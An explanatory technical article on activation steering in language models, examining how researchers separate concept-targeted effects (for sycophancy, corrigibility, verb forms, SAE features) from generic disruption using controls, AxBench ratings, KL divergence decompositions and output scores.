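# Telling targeted steering apart from generic disruption of a language model's outputs

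## What is steering, and how can disruption look like it?

Activation steering changes a language model's behaviour by altering its internal activations while it produces text. It doesn't change the model's trained weights or require a different prompt. Researchers use it to make models more or less flattering, or more or less likely to refuse a request. They also use it to test whether a pattern they have found inside a model has the role they think it has. Both uses depend on knowing why the output changed. An intervention can work because it represents the intended concept, but it can also just disrupt the model's processing in a way that sometimes produces output much like that of successful steering.

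### Adding a vector

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, each of which revises them. The list at a given layer and token position is called an activation. In Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small open model from Meta, an activation holds 4,096 numbers. After the last layer, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities, called the next-token distribution. The software picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

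Steering intervenes partway up the stack. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *STEERCHECK*, an audit protocol for steering studies, write the operation as

h′ = h + cv

where h is the activation at the chosen layer and position, v is the steering direction (a vector with as many entries as h) and c is the steering strength. The later layers receive h′ and compute as usual. A negative c pushes the opposite way along the same line. All this rests on an assumption that many human concepts correspond to directions in the space of activations, so that moving along the "flattery" direction makes the output more flattering.

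The strength c has no natural unit. *Calibrating Lightweight Sparse Autoencoder Feature Steering* (2025) points out that a value that overwhelms one model may barely affect another. Researchers therefore usually try a range of strengths and keep the one that works best, which makes their criterion for "best" important.

### Where directions come from

The simplest recipe, Activation Addition, takes two contrasting prompts, runs both through the model and subtracts one activation from the other. A single pair gives a noisy result, because the two prompts differ in more than the concept. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, average over hundreds of pairs instead. Their method, CAA for short, starts from multiple-choice questions with two answers, one of which shows the behaviour of interest. For corrigibility, roughly a model's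 willingness to let people change it, one question asks whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang. Answer (A) consents and answer (B) doesn't. Each question yields two prompts, identical except for the answer letter at the end, and the steering vector is the average difference:

v = average over all questions of [a(question + matching letter) − a(question + opposite letter)]

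where a(…) is the activation at the position of the answer letter. Everything the two prompts share cancels. At run time Panickssery and colleagues add the vector at every position after the user's prompt. They told Llama 2 7B that people should eat dessert at every meal and asked what it thought. With the sycophancy vector added, it called this a great idea. With the vector subtracted, it regretted that it couldn't recommend the diet.

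The answer letter doesn't cancel within a pair, so if the matching answer were always (A), the average would contain a large "say A" component. To prevent this, *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) randomises which letter, and where relevant which of "Yes" and "No", goes with the behaviour. This precaution is easy to forget, and a vector built without it could do well on a multiple-choice test by promoting a letter rather than the behaviour.

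Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) supply directions ready-made. An SAE is a separate small network that learns to rewrite each activation x as a sum of a few directions drawn from a very large dictionary. In the version that *Steering LLMs?* (2026) sets out, training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₀

where x̂ is the rebuilt activation and z lists how strongly each dictionary entry is active. The first term punishes bad reconstruction. The second counts the active entries, so λ sets the price of using many of them. Each entry is a feature, and a language model typically writes its label after looking at texts on which the feature is active. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the technique to Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* describes the best-known result, a feature that responds to mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge.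 When researchers turned it up, the model's replies began to focus on the bridge.

To steer with a feature, researchers either add its direction to the activation, as in the formula above, or clamp the feature to a chosen value. The feature's label describes which inputs activate the feature, but it doesn't guarantee that steering will have a matching effect on the output. The training objective doesn't constrain how adding the direction changes the output.

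### When the text falls apart

Luo and colleagues list four possible causes when steering changes an output in the hoped-for way: the intended concept, a broadly disruptive direction, an artifact of how the researchers built the vector, and a tendency to oppose the user. Generic disruption is a change in output that many unrelated directions of similar strength would also cause. A targeted effect is a change in the intended concept beyond what generic disruption produces. Both definitions depend on comparison with other directions, so a single steered output, however striking, can't establish a targeted effect.

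Sometimes the disruption is obvious. Panickssery and colleagues found that large multipliers degraded the text, so they limited the range they used. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that steering too strongly with SAE features often makes the model repeat the same token. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) give another example in *AXBENCH*, a benchmark of steering methods. They asked Google's Gemma-2-9B to explain natural selection while steering it towards "positive sentiments and descriptions of enjoyable experiences". One vector produced incoherent text, including the phrase "a good time will be people!" The language model that graded the outputs still gave this one 1 out of 2 for containing the concept, since it included some cheerful words.

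A measure of concept presence alone would therefore reward some wreckage. Perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability that a model assigns to each token of a text, gives one rough check, because it is high when the text is surprising to that model. The AxBench score builds a check into the result itself. A judge model gives each steered response three separate ratings of 0, 1 or 2:

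- concept: how well the response incorporates the intended concept, whatever its grammar
- instruction-following: how closely it relates to what the user asked
- fluency: how natural it reads.

The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, 3 / (1/a + 1/b + 1/c), or zero if any rating is zero. A response rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5. A response rated 2, 2 and 0 scores 0, though its ordinary average is 1.33. The word salad, rated 1, 0 and 0, also scores 0. Wu and colleagues added the fluency rating because a model could otherwise score well with fragments of text related to both the concept and the instruction.

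They tried 14 strengths for each of 500 concepts per test setting, chose the best strength on half of the instructions and reported the score on the other half. Asking for the concept in the prompt averaged 0.894 out of 2, a difference-of-means vector (closely related to CAA) averaged 0.239, and SAE features averaged 0.165. *Steering LLMs?* disputes the SAE result, arguing that SAEs can outperform simple baselines. With every method, outputs followed the instruction less closely as strength increased. It is hard to raise these scores with gibberish, but the fluency ratings may miss milder damage, and the score includes no comparison with an unrelated direction.

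### When the text stays fluent

A steered model can answer fluently, or with a single well-formed word, and still have changed its answer for reasons unrelated to the concept. This is clearest with yes/no questions. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) added concept vectors to the activations of Llama 3.1 8B and asked the model whether it had detected an injected thought. At the earliest layer and highest strength they tried, the gap between the "yes" and "no" logits moved 3.19 towards "yes". This is little evidence of detection, because the same vectors moved the gap by 3.22 on questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment.

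This looks like a general push towards "yes", which is how Hahami and colleagues interpret it. But the right answer to all their comparison questions was "no", so the vectors might instead be weakening whatever answer the model had started with. The unsteered gap on the detection question was −3.96, so a shift of 3.19 brings it to −0.77, which still favours "no" but is much closer to even odds. *Introspection or confusion?*, which reports the same pattern in several small models, favours this second explanation. A generic perturbation moves a confident "no" back towards zero, and at high enough strength the model sometimes agrees that 1 + 1 = 3.

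Reversing the questions can distinguish targeted steering from disruption. *Introspection or entropy?* replaced questions like "Is the Earth flat?" with questions like "Is the Earth round?" in 14 open models. A push towards "yes" should strengthen a correct "yes" to the reversed question, while flattening should weaken it. Qwen-8B and Gemma-27B moved strongly towards "no" on the reversed factual questions, as expected from flattening, but Gemma-1B moved towards "yes". The pattern was clearer when the questions were sorted by their unsteered answers: large gaps between "yes" and "no" shrank towards zero, whichever answer was favoured. I expect real steering vectors to mix the two effects in proportions that depend on the model and the layer. In the Llama experiment, injections from the ninth layer up moved both kinds of question slightly further towards "no", which neither a push towards "yes"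 nor flattening explains.

A subtler case is a vector that makes a model contradict the user rather than stick to the facts. Luo and colleagues built vectors meant to make two models stick to the facts when a user is wrong, and tested them on 64 facts, each in one version where the user asserts something false and another where the user is right. With the vectors, both models did better when the user was wrong, under both ways of scoring the answers. But in three of the four combinations of model and scoring method, they did worse when the user was right. The vectors seem to have made the models more likely to disagree with users, which looks the same as truthfulness when the user is wrong. This isn't necessarily generic disruption, since a random direction might not produce it, but it isn't the targeted effect either. A study that tested only mistaken users would have missed the problem.

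### A worked example

If an unsteered model answers "yes" to a yes/no question 10% of the time, and steering towards "yes" raises this to 25%, the odds of "yes" rise from 1:9 to 1:3.

A vector that carries the concept behind this question could raise the probability from 10% to 25% by tripling the odds. A vector that merely flattens the model's answers could produce the same change by halving the log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds, which here equals the gap between the two logits). The 25% alone is therefore not enough to tell which kind of vector was used.

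If we reverse the sign of each vector to steer towards "no", the vector that carries the concept divides the odds of "yes" by three, and "yes" falls to 3.6%. The flattening vector is still a perturbation of the same size, so if the damage doesn't depend on the sign, "yes" rises to 25% again, even though we were steering towards "no".

| What the vector does | Steered towards "yes" | Steered towards "no" | Unrelated question, normally 10% "yes", steered towards "yes" | Unrelated question, normally 90% "yes", steered towards "yes" |
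|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carries the concept | 25% | 3.6% | 10% | 90% |
| Pushes towards "yes" in general | 25% | 3.6% | 25% | 96.4% |
| Flattens the answers | 25% | 25% | 25% | 75% |

The general push towards "yes" in the middle row reverses when the steering's sign is flipped, so the test that detects flattening misses it. You can distinguish it from targeted steering only by checking the answers to unrelated questions.

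Published results contain hints of both problems. Panickssery and colleagues report the average probability that Llama 2 13B Chat gave to the answer matching each behaviour, over 50 test questions. For sycophancy, it was 0.63 without steering, 0.60 with the vector added and 0.56 with it subtracted. Adding and subtracting the vector both moved the average towards one half, and the same happened under system prompts that encouraged or discouraged sycophancy. Flattening would produce this pattern, but the shifts are small, and a vector that worked as intended on some questions and had the opposite effect on others could produce similar averages.

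The corrigibility score rose from 0.57 to 0.83 with the vector added and fell to 0.45 with it subtracted. Flattening can't explain the rise. Even if it acted only on the questions where the model favoured the non-corrigible answer, and brought all of them to even odds, the average would stay below 0.79. A general push towards agreement could explain it, though. In the question about slang, the corrigible answer begins with "Yes", so unless other questions in the set balance it, a vector that made the model more agreeable in general would also raise the corrigibility score.

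## What does KL divergence say about a steering effect?

KL divergence measures how far steering has moved a model's next-token distribution. Its value doesn't depend on which concept the steering was meant for, so a large KL can come from a targeted effect, generic disruption or both. However, the total splits exactly into parts, one of which covers only the tokens outside the concept.

### Three parts

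If p is the unsteered distribution and p′ the steered one, then

KL(p‖p′) = Σ p(y) ln [p(y) / p′(y)]

where the sum runs over every token y in the vocabulary. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

Now pick out the tokens that express the concept. Let m be their total probability without steering and m′ their total with it. The chain rule for KL divergence gives

KL(p‖p′) = d(m‖m′) + m · KL(among concept tokens) + (1 − m) · KL(among other tokens)

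The first part, d(m‖m′) = m ln(m/m′) + (1 − m) ln[(1 − m)/(1 − m′)], depends only on the concept tokens' total probability. The second uses the KL between the concept tokens' probabilities before and after steering, each set rescaled to sum to one. The third does the same for all the other tokens. *FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measures side effects with off-target KL, which is the KL among these other tokens without the weight 1 − m.

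Suppose that one token expresses the concept and three don't:

| | Concept token | Other tokens | First part | Third part | Total KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.10 | 0.45, 0.27, 0.18 | | | |
| Feature A | 0.60 | 0.20, 0.12, 0.08 | 0.551 | 0 | 0.551 |
| Feature B | 0.10 | 0.0855, 0.27, 0.5445 | 0 | 0.548 | 0.548 |

The second part is zero here because there is only one concept token. Feature A takes probability from the other three tokens in proportion to their original probabilities, so they stay in the ratio 5:3:2, and its total KL is 0.1 ln(0.1/0.6) + 0.9 ln(0.9/0.4) ≈ 0.551. Feature B leaves the concept at 10% but changes which unrelated token is most likely. Its off-target KL is 0.609, which has a weight of 0.9, so its total KL is 0.548, almost the same as A's. Token confidence, the average negative log-probability of the k most likely next tokens, is also computed without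 reference to the concept.

KL also doesn't show whether steering made the concept token more or less likely. A feature that cut the token's probability from 10% to about 0.016%, and left the ratios among the other tokens unchanged, would score 0.55 nats too. The order of the two distributions also matters. KL(p′‖p) is 0.75 for feature A and 0.46 for feature B, so a study that puts the steered distribution first would rank A well above B.

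### Small steps

For small steering vectors KL takes a much simpler form. Steering changes the logit of each token y by some amount δ(y), and the steered probabilities are p′(y) = p(y)e^δ(y) / E[e^δ], where E is the average over tokens weighted by their unsteered probabilities. Substituting this into the formula for KL gives

KL(p‖p′) = ln E[e^δ] − E[δ] ≈ ½ Var(δ)

The approximation comes from expanding the logarithm for small δ. The terms in E[δ] cancel, leaving half the variance. This makes sense because adding the same amount to every logit changes neither the probabilities nor the variance.

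The next step is to get from the steering vector v to the logit changes. Let J be the matrix of rates at which the final activation responds to changes at the steered layer, and U the matrix that turns the final activation into logits. For small v, δ ≈ UJv, and so

KL ≈ ½ vᵀGv, with G = JᵀHJ and H = Uᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)U

H is the Fisher information of the output, which measures how sensitive the next-token distribution is to each direction in the final activation. Multiplying H by J on both sides gives the corresponding sensitivity at the steered layer. Doubling the steering strength quadruples the KL.

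The formula has no fitted constants, so it is easy to test. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (Picozzi, 2026) compared its predictions with measured KL for 99 small perturbations across 11 models. The ratio of measured to predicted KL had a median of 1.000 and ranged from 0.948 to 1.224.

### The most disruptive direction and the most efficient one

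If a unit vector v has components aᵢ along G's eigenvectors, then vᵀGv = Σ λᵢaᵢ², where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues. The aᵢ² sum to one, so the largest possible value is the top eigenvalue, reached when v points along the top eigenvector. G depends on the model, the layer and the prompt, but not on the concept. Researchers who searched all vectors of a given small length for the one with the largest KL would therefore find the same direction whether they were interested in flattery or the Golden Gate Bridge.

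The concept comes in through q, the gradient of a concept score, such as the log-odds of the concept tokens, with respect to the activation. A small vector v changes the score by about qᵀv. The vector that achieves a given change ρ with the least KL divergence is approximately the one that minimises ½vᵀGv subject to qᵀv = ρ. It satisfies Gv = νq for some number ν, so v points along G⁺q. (G⁺ is the pseudoinverse, which inverts G along eigenvectors with nonzero eigenvalues; q must have no component outside their span.) Along each of these eigenvectors, the component of v is proportional to qᵢ/λᵢ, where qᵢ is the component of q and λᵢ is the eigenvalue. Compared with the plain gradient, v puts relatively less weight on directions to which the whole output is sensitive, and it matches the top eigenvector only if q already points that way.

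For example, suppose an activation has just two entries, G is diagonal with values 100 and 1, and q = (1, 1). If we scale each vector to a KL of 0.005 nats, the top eigenvector raises the concept score by 0.01, the plain gradient by 0.02 and G⁺q by 0.10.

Real models are more lopsided than that. Wang and colleagues computed G exactly for GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with 768 numbers per activation, and found that the eigenvalues fell by more than six orders of magnitude within the first few hundred directions. For Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, with 4,096 numbers per activation, they could only approximate the 50 or so largest eigenvalues. An entropy-based count put the effective number of directions between three and six, depending on the layer. Vectors of equal length can therefore differ enormously in KL, which is why control directions are matched on KL rather than length.

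Picozzi's experiment with SAE features shows that the size of an effect and its targeting need separate measurements. Picozzi set active features of Pythia-410M, a small open model, to zero one at a time, in 303 interventions. The KL predicted from G, which estimates the overall change in the output, had a rank correlation of 0.997 with the measured KL. To predict what fraction of the probability change fell on a chosen token, Picozzi divided the squared effect on that token's score by the predicted KL. This ratio had a rank correlation of 0.935 with the measured fraction.

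### Larger steps and longer texts

The steps that researchers use in practice are often too large for the small-step formula. The formula estimates KL as half the variance of the logit changes, which gives 0.30 for feature A and 0.58 for feature B, though their true KLs are almost equal. Picozzi found that a related prediction, of how much more off-target disturbance the plain gradient causes than a direction corrected with G, became less accurate as the steps grew. The measured ratio averaged 0.918 of the predicted ratio at the smallest of three step sizes and 0.755 at the largest.

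At very high steering strengths, KL stops growing. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, studied cross-entropy, the average negative log-probability that the model gives to the token that comes next. In their simplified model, which predicts its training data perfectly, the rise in cross-entropy under steering equals the average KL(p‖p′). They proved that this rise grows with the square of the strength near zero. For transformers steered at every position, they also proved that the output stops depending on the prompt as strength increases, so cross-entropy levels off. Their experiments on real language models showed both patterns. On the plateau, KL only measures how far the model's unsteered output distribution is from one fixed distribution.

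The KL also depends on which text it is measured on. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (Entesari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) expresses the KL for a whole response as the sum of the expected KLs at each position, averaged over text that the steered model writes. One changed token early on alters the context for everything after it. Measuring on text from the unsteered model is easier but misses this effect. That omission matters if a study uses KL as an upper limit on damage.

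Entesari and colleagues optimised steering vectors at the final activation to raise a reward model's score, with a penalty based on the small-step formula. On 100 prompts with a 1.2-billion-parameter model, the summed KL on unsteered text was 47.5 nats with the penalty and 162.2 without it. The reward was no worse with the penalty (9.60, against 9.31 without). The unpenalised vectors were only 1.4 times as long, which would account for about a doubling of KL under the squared rule. Much of the remaining increase probably comes from their direction, although the rule may not hold for steps this large.

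### Steering at the final layer

G⁺q gives the least total KL for a given change in the concept, but that total includes the change the researcher wants, so it doesn't show whether G⁺q also does the least harm elsewhere. In *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) answered that question for the final layer, where J drops out and G equals H.

They describe a concept by pairs of tokens, such as "father" and "mother" for gender or "run" and "runs" for verb form, and leave all other tokens unpaired. Their proof needs a separability condition: the odds between the two members must be the same in every pair. If "runs" is three times as likely as "run", "builds" must be three times as likely as "build". The total then splits as

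KL(p‖p′) = m · KL(choice of form) + KL(everything else)

Here m is the pairs' total unsteered probability, and "everything else" counts each pair as a single outcome alongside the unpaired tokens. Every steering vector that reaches the chosen concept score makes the same change to the choice of form, so the first term is fixed, and the vector with the least total KL also has the least KL in the second term. This argument applies to steps of any size, but it requires separability at the starting distribution and at every distribution the steering could reach at that score. It also requires the score to determine the concept's probability exactly. Park and colleagues call this last requirement stringent, and say that separability may not always hold in practice.

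Park and colleagues' method, dual steering, takes many small steps, solving HΔ = εβ for each step Δ. Here β is a linear probe, a direction used to read the concept from the final activation, and ε sets the step size. The solution is G⁺q for the final layer, apart from a small term that keeps the equation solvable. Ordinary steering adds β directly. They compared the two methods on Gemma-3-4B, for verb forms and for English to French, and on MetaCLIP-2, a model that matches images with text.

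One experiment steered the model towards third-person verbs on the prompt "Author gives an insight into what it costs US taxpayers to build and". During steering, the ordinary method gave a good deal of probability to unrelated words such as "to". Dual steering moved probability from "maintain" and "operate" to "maintains" and "operates". Ordinary steering did about as well as dual steering on off-target KL when it happened to keep the pairs' total probability steady, as it often did when the probe was a difference of mean activations. Even then, the ranking of the off-target tokens could shift.

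### FishBack

Most steering happens at intermediate layers. FishBack uses G in place of H to extend the approach to these layers. Wang and colleagues tested it on three verb forms: third person ("run" to "runs"), progressive ("running") and past tense ("ran"). They drew prompts from web text, with 50 per concept at each layer for GPT-2 Small and Llama-3-8B, and 100 for Qwen3-8B. Each method had to raise the inflected forms' share of the verb probability to 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. They compared off-target KL only where both methods had reached the same target on the same prompt, so the size of the concept change can't explain the differences.

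The comparison included the published methods CAA, Activation Addition, ITI, ReFT and Representation Surgery. ITI takes directions from probes on individual attention heads, ReFT trains the intervention, and Representation Surgery fits an affine map. For each method, the table gives the median ratio of its off-target KL to FishBack's and the percentage of cases in which FishBack's was lower.

| Compared with FishBack | GPT-2 Small | Llama-3-8B, early and middle layers | Qwen3-8B, early and middle layers |
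|---|---|---|---|
| CAA | 1.42 (69%) | 2.22 (69%) | 1.77 (71%) |
| Activation Addition | 6.52 (94%) | 3.50 (85%) | 2.93 (85%) |
| ITI | 2.01 (80%) | 3.08 (78%) | 3.61 (88%) |
| ReFT | 2.67 (87%) | 2.20 (71%) | 1.93 (70%) |
| Representation Surgery | 1.97 (81%) | 2.75 (77%) | 2.11 (75%) |
| Plain gradient q | 1.30 (80%) | 1.79 (70%) | 2.45 (87%) |

FishBack lowered off-target KL by median factors of 1.4 to 6.5 against the published methods on GPT-2 Small, and of 1.8 to 3.6 on the two larger models. Some of this advantage comes from computing a new direction for every prompt rather than from G, since CAA applies one vector to all prompts. The plain gradient is also computed for each prompt, so the comparison with it in the last row is the better test of G. The factors there are 1.3 to 2.5. Wang and colleagues didn't apply exactly G⁺q, because it can make very slow progress towards the target.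 They instead combined a fixed share of q with the part of G⁺q at right angles to q.

The figures for the larger models leave out the late layers, about three quarters of the way up, where the advantage mostly disappeared. At layer 24 of Llama-3-8B, 1 of 18 comparisons was significant after correction for multiple testing, compared with 10 at the middle layer. At layer 27 of Qwen3-8B, 2 of 18 were significant, compared with all 18 at the middle layer. Wang and colleagues attribute this to G being less lopsided in the late layers, which leaves less to correct. That fits Qwen, where the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue they retained fell from 18,000 at the middle layer to 2,900 at the late one, but it fits Llama poorly, since the ratio there barely changed (4,000 to 3,900). On GPT-2 Small, the advantage held at the deepest layer they tested.

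A bigger problem is that FishBack's off-target KL leaves out probability that moves from verbs to unrelated words, which is the failure that Park and colleagues saw with ordinary steering. FishBack's concept tokens include both members of each pair, so the intended change from "run" to "runs" belongs to the second part of the chain rule. The move to unrelated words belongs to the first part, which off-target KL doesn't include. Suppose "run" has probability 0.70, "runs" 0.10 and two unrelated words 0.12 and 0.08, and steering changes these to 0.20, 0.20, 0.36 and 0.24. The unrelated words have gone from 20% of the probability to 60%, but they are still in the ratio 3:2, so FishBack's off-target KL is zero. Park and colleagues' version, which counts each pair as one outcome, gives 0.33 nats.

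Wang and colleagues argue that their measure captures most of the side effects because the concept tokens have little of the probability. But they kept only prompts where the three likeliest next tokens were all concept tokens and together had at least 0.7 of the probability. The third part of the KL therefore has a weight of at most 0.3. The optimality proof concerns Park and colleagues' version and doesn't carry over to the quantity in the table. FishBack disturbs the balance among unrelated words less than the other methods, at least on prompts where a verb is due next. Only the first part of the KL would show how much probability each method shifted to those words.

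## Do scores tied to a concept's own words find features that steer?

KL divergence can be the same whether steering fills the output with the intended concept or with something unrelated. A measure can avoid this by counting only a rise in the words that the steering direction points to. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) introduces such a measure, the output score, to choose SAE features for steering. Selecting features by output score gives better ones than not selecting, but a feature that makes the model repeat one word can also score highly.

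### From a direction to a list of words

The score needs a list of tokens that each feature should promote. Arad and colleagues get the list from the logit lens, which applies the model's final step to a vector from an earlier layer:

logits = U LN(x)

Here LN is the model's final normalisation, which rescales the vector, and U is again the matrix that produces the logits. If x is an activation, the result is roughly what the model would predict if it stopped at the activation's layer. If x is a feature's direction, the result ranks tokens by how strongly the direction would promote them if it reached the output unchanged. Arad and colleagues keep the top 20 tokens. For one feature at layer 22, the top five are all forms of "hair".

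Later layers usually change a direction, though, before it reaches the output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that the lens assumes an intermediate activation is already in the format the output layer uses, and that it doesn't test what the decoded tokens do in the model's computation. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) adds that if a component works mainly through later components, projecting it directly onto the vocabulary shows only a side effect. The list is therefore a prediction of what the feature will do, and the output score tests that prediction.

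### The output score and the input score

The test takes four steps:

1. Run the model on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and note the largest activation of any SAE feature at the chosen layer.
2. Add ten times that value to the feature being tested, rebuild the layer's activation from the SAE and let the later layers run.
3. Find the listed token that now ranks highest in the next-token distribution, and record its rank r and probability p.
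4. Compute (1 − r/|V|) · p, where |V| is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, and subtract the same quantity for the unsteered model.

In practice, the rank barely affects the output score. A token with a probability of 1% can't rank below 100th, and Gemma 2's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so the token's weight is at least 0.9996. The output score is therefore almost exactly the probability of the most likely listed token, minus its value without steering. The "hair" feature scores 0.81, so the steered model gives a form of "hair" a probability of about 81% immediately after "In my experience,".

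Arad and colleagues compute the input score without steering. They take up to 100 sentences in which the feature is strongly active, find the token in each where its activation peaks, and calculate what fraction of these tokens are on the logit-lens list. The "hair" feature scores zero. Another feature, which responds to the word "primary" and whose list starts with forms of that word, has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005.

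Steering with the "primary" feature had no clear effect at moderate strength. At high strength the model repeated "school", as if continuing from the word "primary". The feature seems to mark the current word as "primary", and later layers then predict what usually follows. So a feature with a near-zero output score can still affect the output, and in a way that is related to the concept.

Arad and colleagues sampled 100 features from every layer of Gemma-2 2B and 9B, for totals of 2,600 and 4,200. Features in the first half of each model tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. The pattern reversed in the last third, and both scores were low in the layers between. Few features scored high on both. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, found a similar mismatch with a different method. Among the features whose triggers and effects they could both describe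 reliably, 70.7% had descriptions that weren't equivalent.

### Does the score predict steering?

To test this, Arad and colleagues steered with each feature as the model continued 50 neutral openings, such as "She saw a", for up to 20 tokens each. They counted how many listed tokens appeared in each text, a measure they call generation success.

They also chose a strength for each feature from 12 values. The strength with the highest count would often produce text like "hair hair hair", so they picked the one with the highest ratio of generation success to perplexity. If a stronger setting doubled the count but tripled the perplexity, the ratio would fall by a third and they would choose the weaker setting. They excluded any strength that produced more than three listed tokens per text on average.

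This cap matters because repetitive text can have low perplexity. After five "hair"s, for example, a sixth is easy to predict. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) found that common detectors of loops and abnormal lengths missed degeneration in some sets of steered texts where lexical diversity had fallen to a third of normal. Scoring texts by their likelihood under the unsteered model, which perplexity is based on, also counted repeated phrases as successes.

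Without selection, average generation success was about 0.5 to 0.6. Keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.9 raised it to between 1.1 and 1.4. Even a threshold of 0.01 removed about 60% of the features and raised the average by roughly 0.4. Part of the gain comes from dropping features from early layers, but selecting by score also helps within the later layers, where the average rose from about 0.8 to the same range of 1.1 to 1.4.

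Random subsets of the same size showed no significant improvement, but this is a weak control because a random subset has the same expected average as the full set. It rules out a sampling accident but doesn't compare the features with unrelated directions. The outcome also closely resembles the score, since both use the same 20 tokens and "In my experience," is one of the 50 openings. The experiment shows that a one-token test predicts which words will appear in a short text, which is useful for screening thousands of features, but it doesn't show that the text expresses the concept.

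### The AxBench results

AxBench is a more independent test because its ratings for concept, instruction-following and fluency don't depend on the feature's token list. Arad and colleagues used 1,000 pairs of a concept and an SAE feature from two layers of the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B. They discarded pairs whose feature had an output score below a given threshold and averaged the rest.

| Minimum output score | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
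|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| 0.0001 | 0.325 | 0.401 |
| 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
| 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

At layer 20, the strictest filter nearly doubled the average, but the new average was still only half the 1.075 that Wu and colleagues reported for prompting.

Filtering raised Arad and colleagues' own scores by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31. They describe the improvement as two- to threefold, but that compares their filtered features with the unfiltered scores that Wu and colleagues reported, 0.191 at layer 20 and 0.140 at layer 31. Most of the apparent improvement at layer 31 was present before filtering.

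Arad and colleagues suggest that different instructions or an unstable judge might explain the higher starting point. Their averaging method may have contributed too. They average each of the three ratings over five responses and then take the harmonic mean, whereas Wu and colleagues take the harmonic mean for each response and then average. Averaging first can raise the score but never lower it. For example, if one response gets 2, 2 and 2 and another gets 0, 2 and 2, averaging first gives 1.5 and averaging last gives 1.

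Filtering also removes concepts from the average. Each concept comes with one feature, so dropping a low-scoring feature drops its concept too, while the figures for prompting and other methods cover the full set. The result shows that the output score can identify concepts for which the available SAE feature works well, but not that it can find a better feature for a given concept. Other selection methods have since done better on steering benchmarks, including the agent that Liu and colleagues built to test and revise feature descriptions, and selection by token confidence in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025).

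### How disruption can earn a high score

The output score does exclude disruption that scatters probability evenly over the whole vocabulary, because each token then gets only about 0.000004 and the feature scores close to zero. Feature B from the earlier KL example only rearranged the unrelated tokens, so it would score exactly zero if the concept token were the only one on its list.

But the score includes no penalty for damage. "Hair" is an odd word to follow "In my experience,", and a model that gives it a probability of 81% has largely stopped responding to its prompt. By the chain rule, raising a token from almost nothing to 90% requires a KL divergence of at least ln(1/0.1), or about 2.3 nats, so a threshold of 0.9 selects features with a large effect on the output. At a well-chosen strength, the "hair" feature produced a readable sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess, but at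 high strength it produced only the word "hair". The output score is measured at one large, fixed strength and on one token, so it can't show whether any range of strengths produces readable text.

Features with high input and output scores show the problem. One has "contact" at the top of its token list and "lenses" further down. Its output score of 0.215 would pass the strictest filter in the AxBench test, but steering with it produced "the lenses of the lenses of the lenses", and every "lenses" counts towards generation success. Arad and colleagues found that features with high input scores tended to produce words that commonly accompany the top listed token, and they suggest that such features may be worse for steering even when their output scores are high.

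A random direction also has a top-20 token list. When a large enough multiple of a direction is added in the last few layers, the final activation points almost entirely along that direction, so the listed tokens rank highest more or less by construction. How much probability they get depends on how far they stand out from the rest of the vocabulary. Arad and colleagues didn't score random directions, so it is unclear how much of a late-layer feature's score reflects anything the SAE learned.

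Another difficulty is that abstract concepts such as caution or sarcasm may have no characteristic tokens. A feature could make a whole answer more cautious without promoting any particular word after "In my experience,". *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) suggests a way to find the features that a word-based test applies to. It checks whether a feature's top ten tokens are spelled alike and have similar embeddings, and whether the feature's effect is concentrated on few tokens.

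Even when a concept has a characteristic word, a feature may promote that word without producing the concept. Lin, Sondhi and Qi (2026), in *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality*, give the example of a feature that makes a model go back over its reasoning. The feature might represent uncertainty, or it might simply make the model more likely to write "Wait". If "Wait" is on the concept's word list, the feature would score well either way.

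### Choosing features from activations alone

Many studies rank features by how closely each one's activity is associated with a behaviour in example texts, then steer with the top k. They don't measure the features' effect on the output when selecting them. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, tested four such rankings. For each, they kept the top 50 features and drew another 50 at random from those ranked 50th to 150th. Over 32 draws, some of these mixtures steered better than the original top 100.

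They attribute this partly to feature splitting, in which an SAE divides one concept among several similar features, some of which rank low. Their method takes a high-ranked feature, adds its nearest neighbours by cosine similarity from the top 2k, and repeats until it has k features. It gives less weight to neighbours that are less similar to the high-ranked features. Across three tasks on Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2-2B, this improved average success in all 24 comparisons, by 0.02 to 4.5 percentage points (median about 1.2), and barely changed measured fluency.

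The largest gain, from 80.8% to 85.3% success, came from making Llama-2-7B less toxic with features ranked by their difference in mean activation. It should be interpreted with some caution because meaningless text is rarely toxic, so disrupting the model can raise its success score. With more features, the same setup had produced abnormally high success because the model stopped producing meaningful text. The reported gain used only 100 features to avoid this problem, and fluency held steady.

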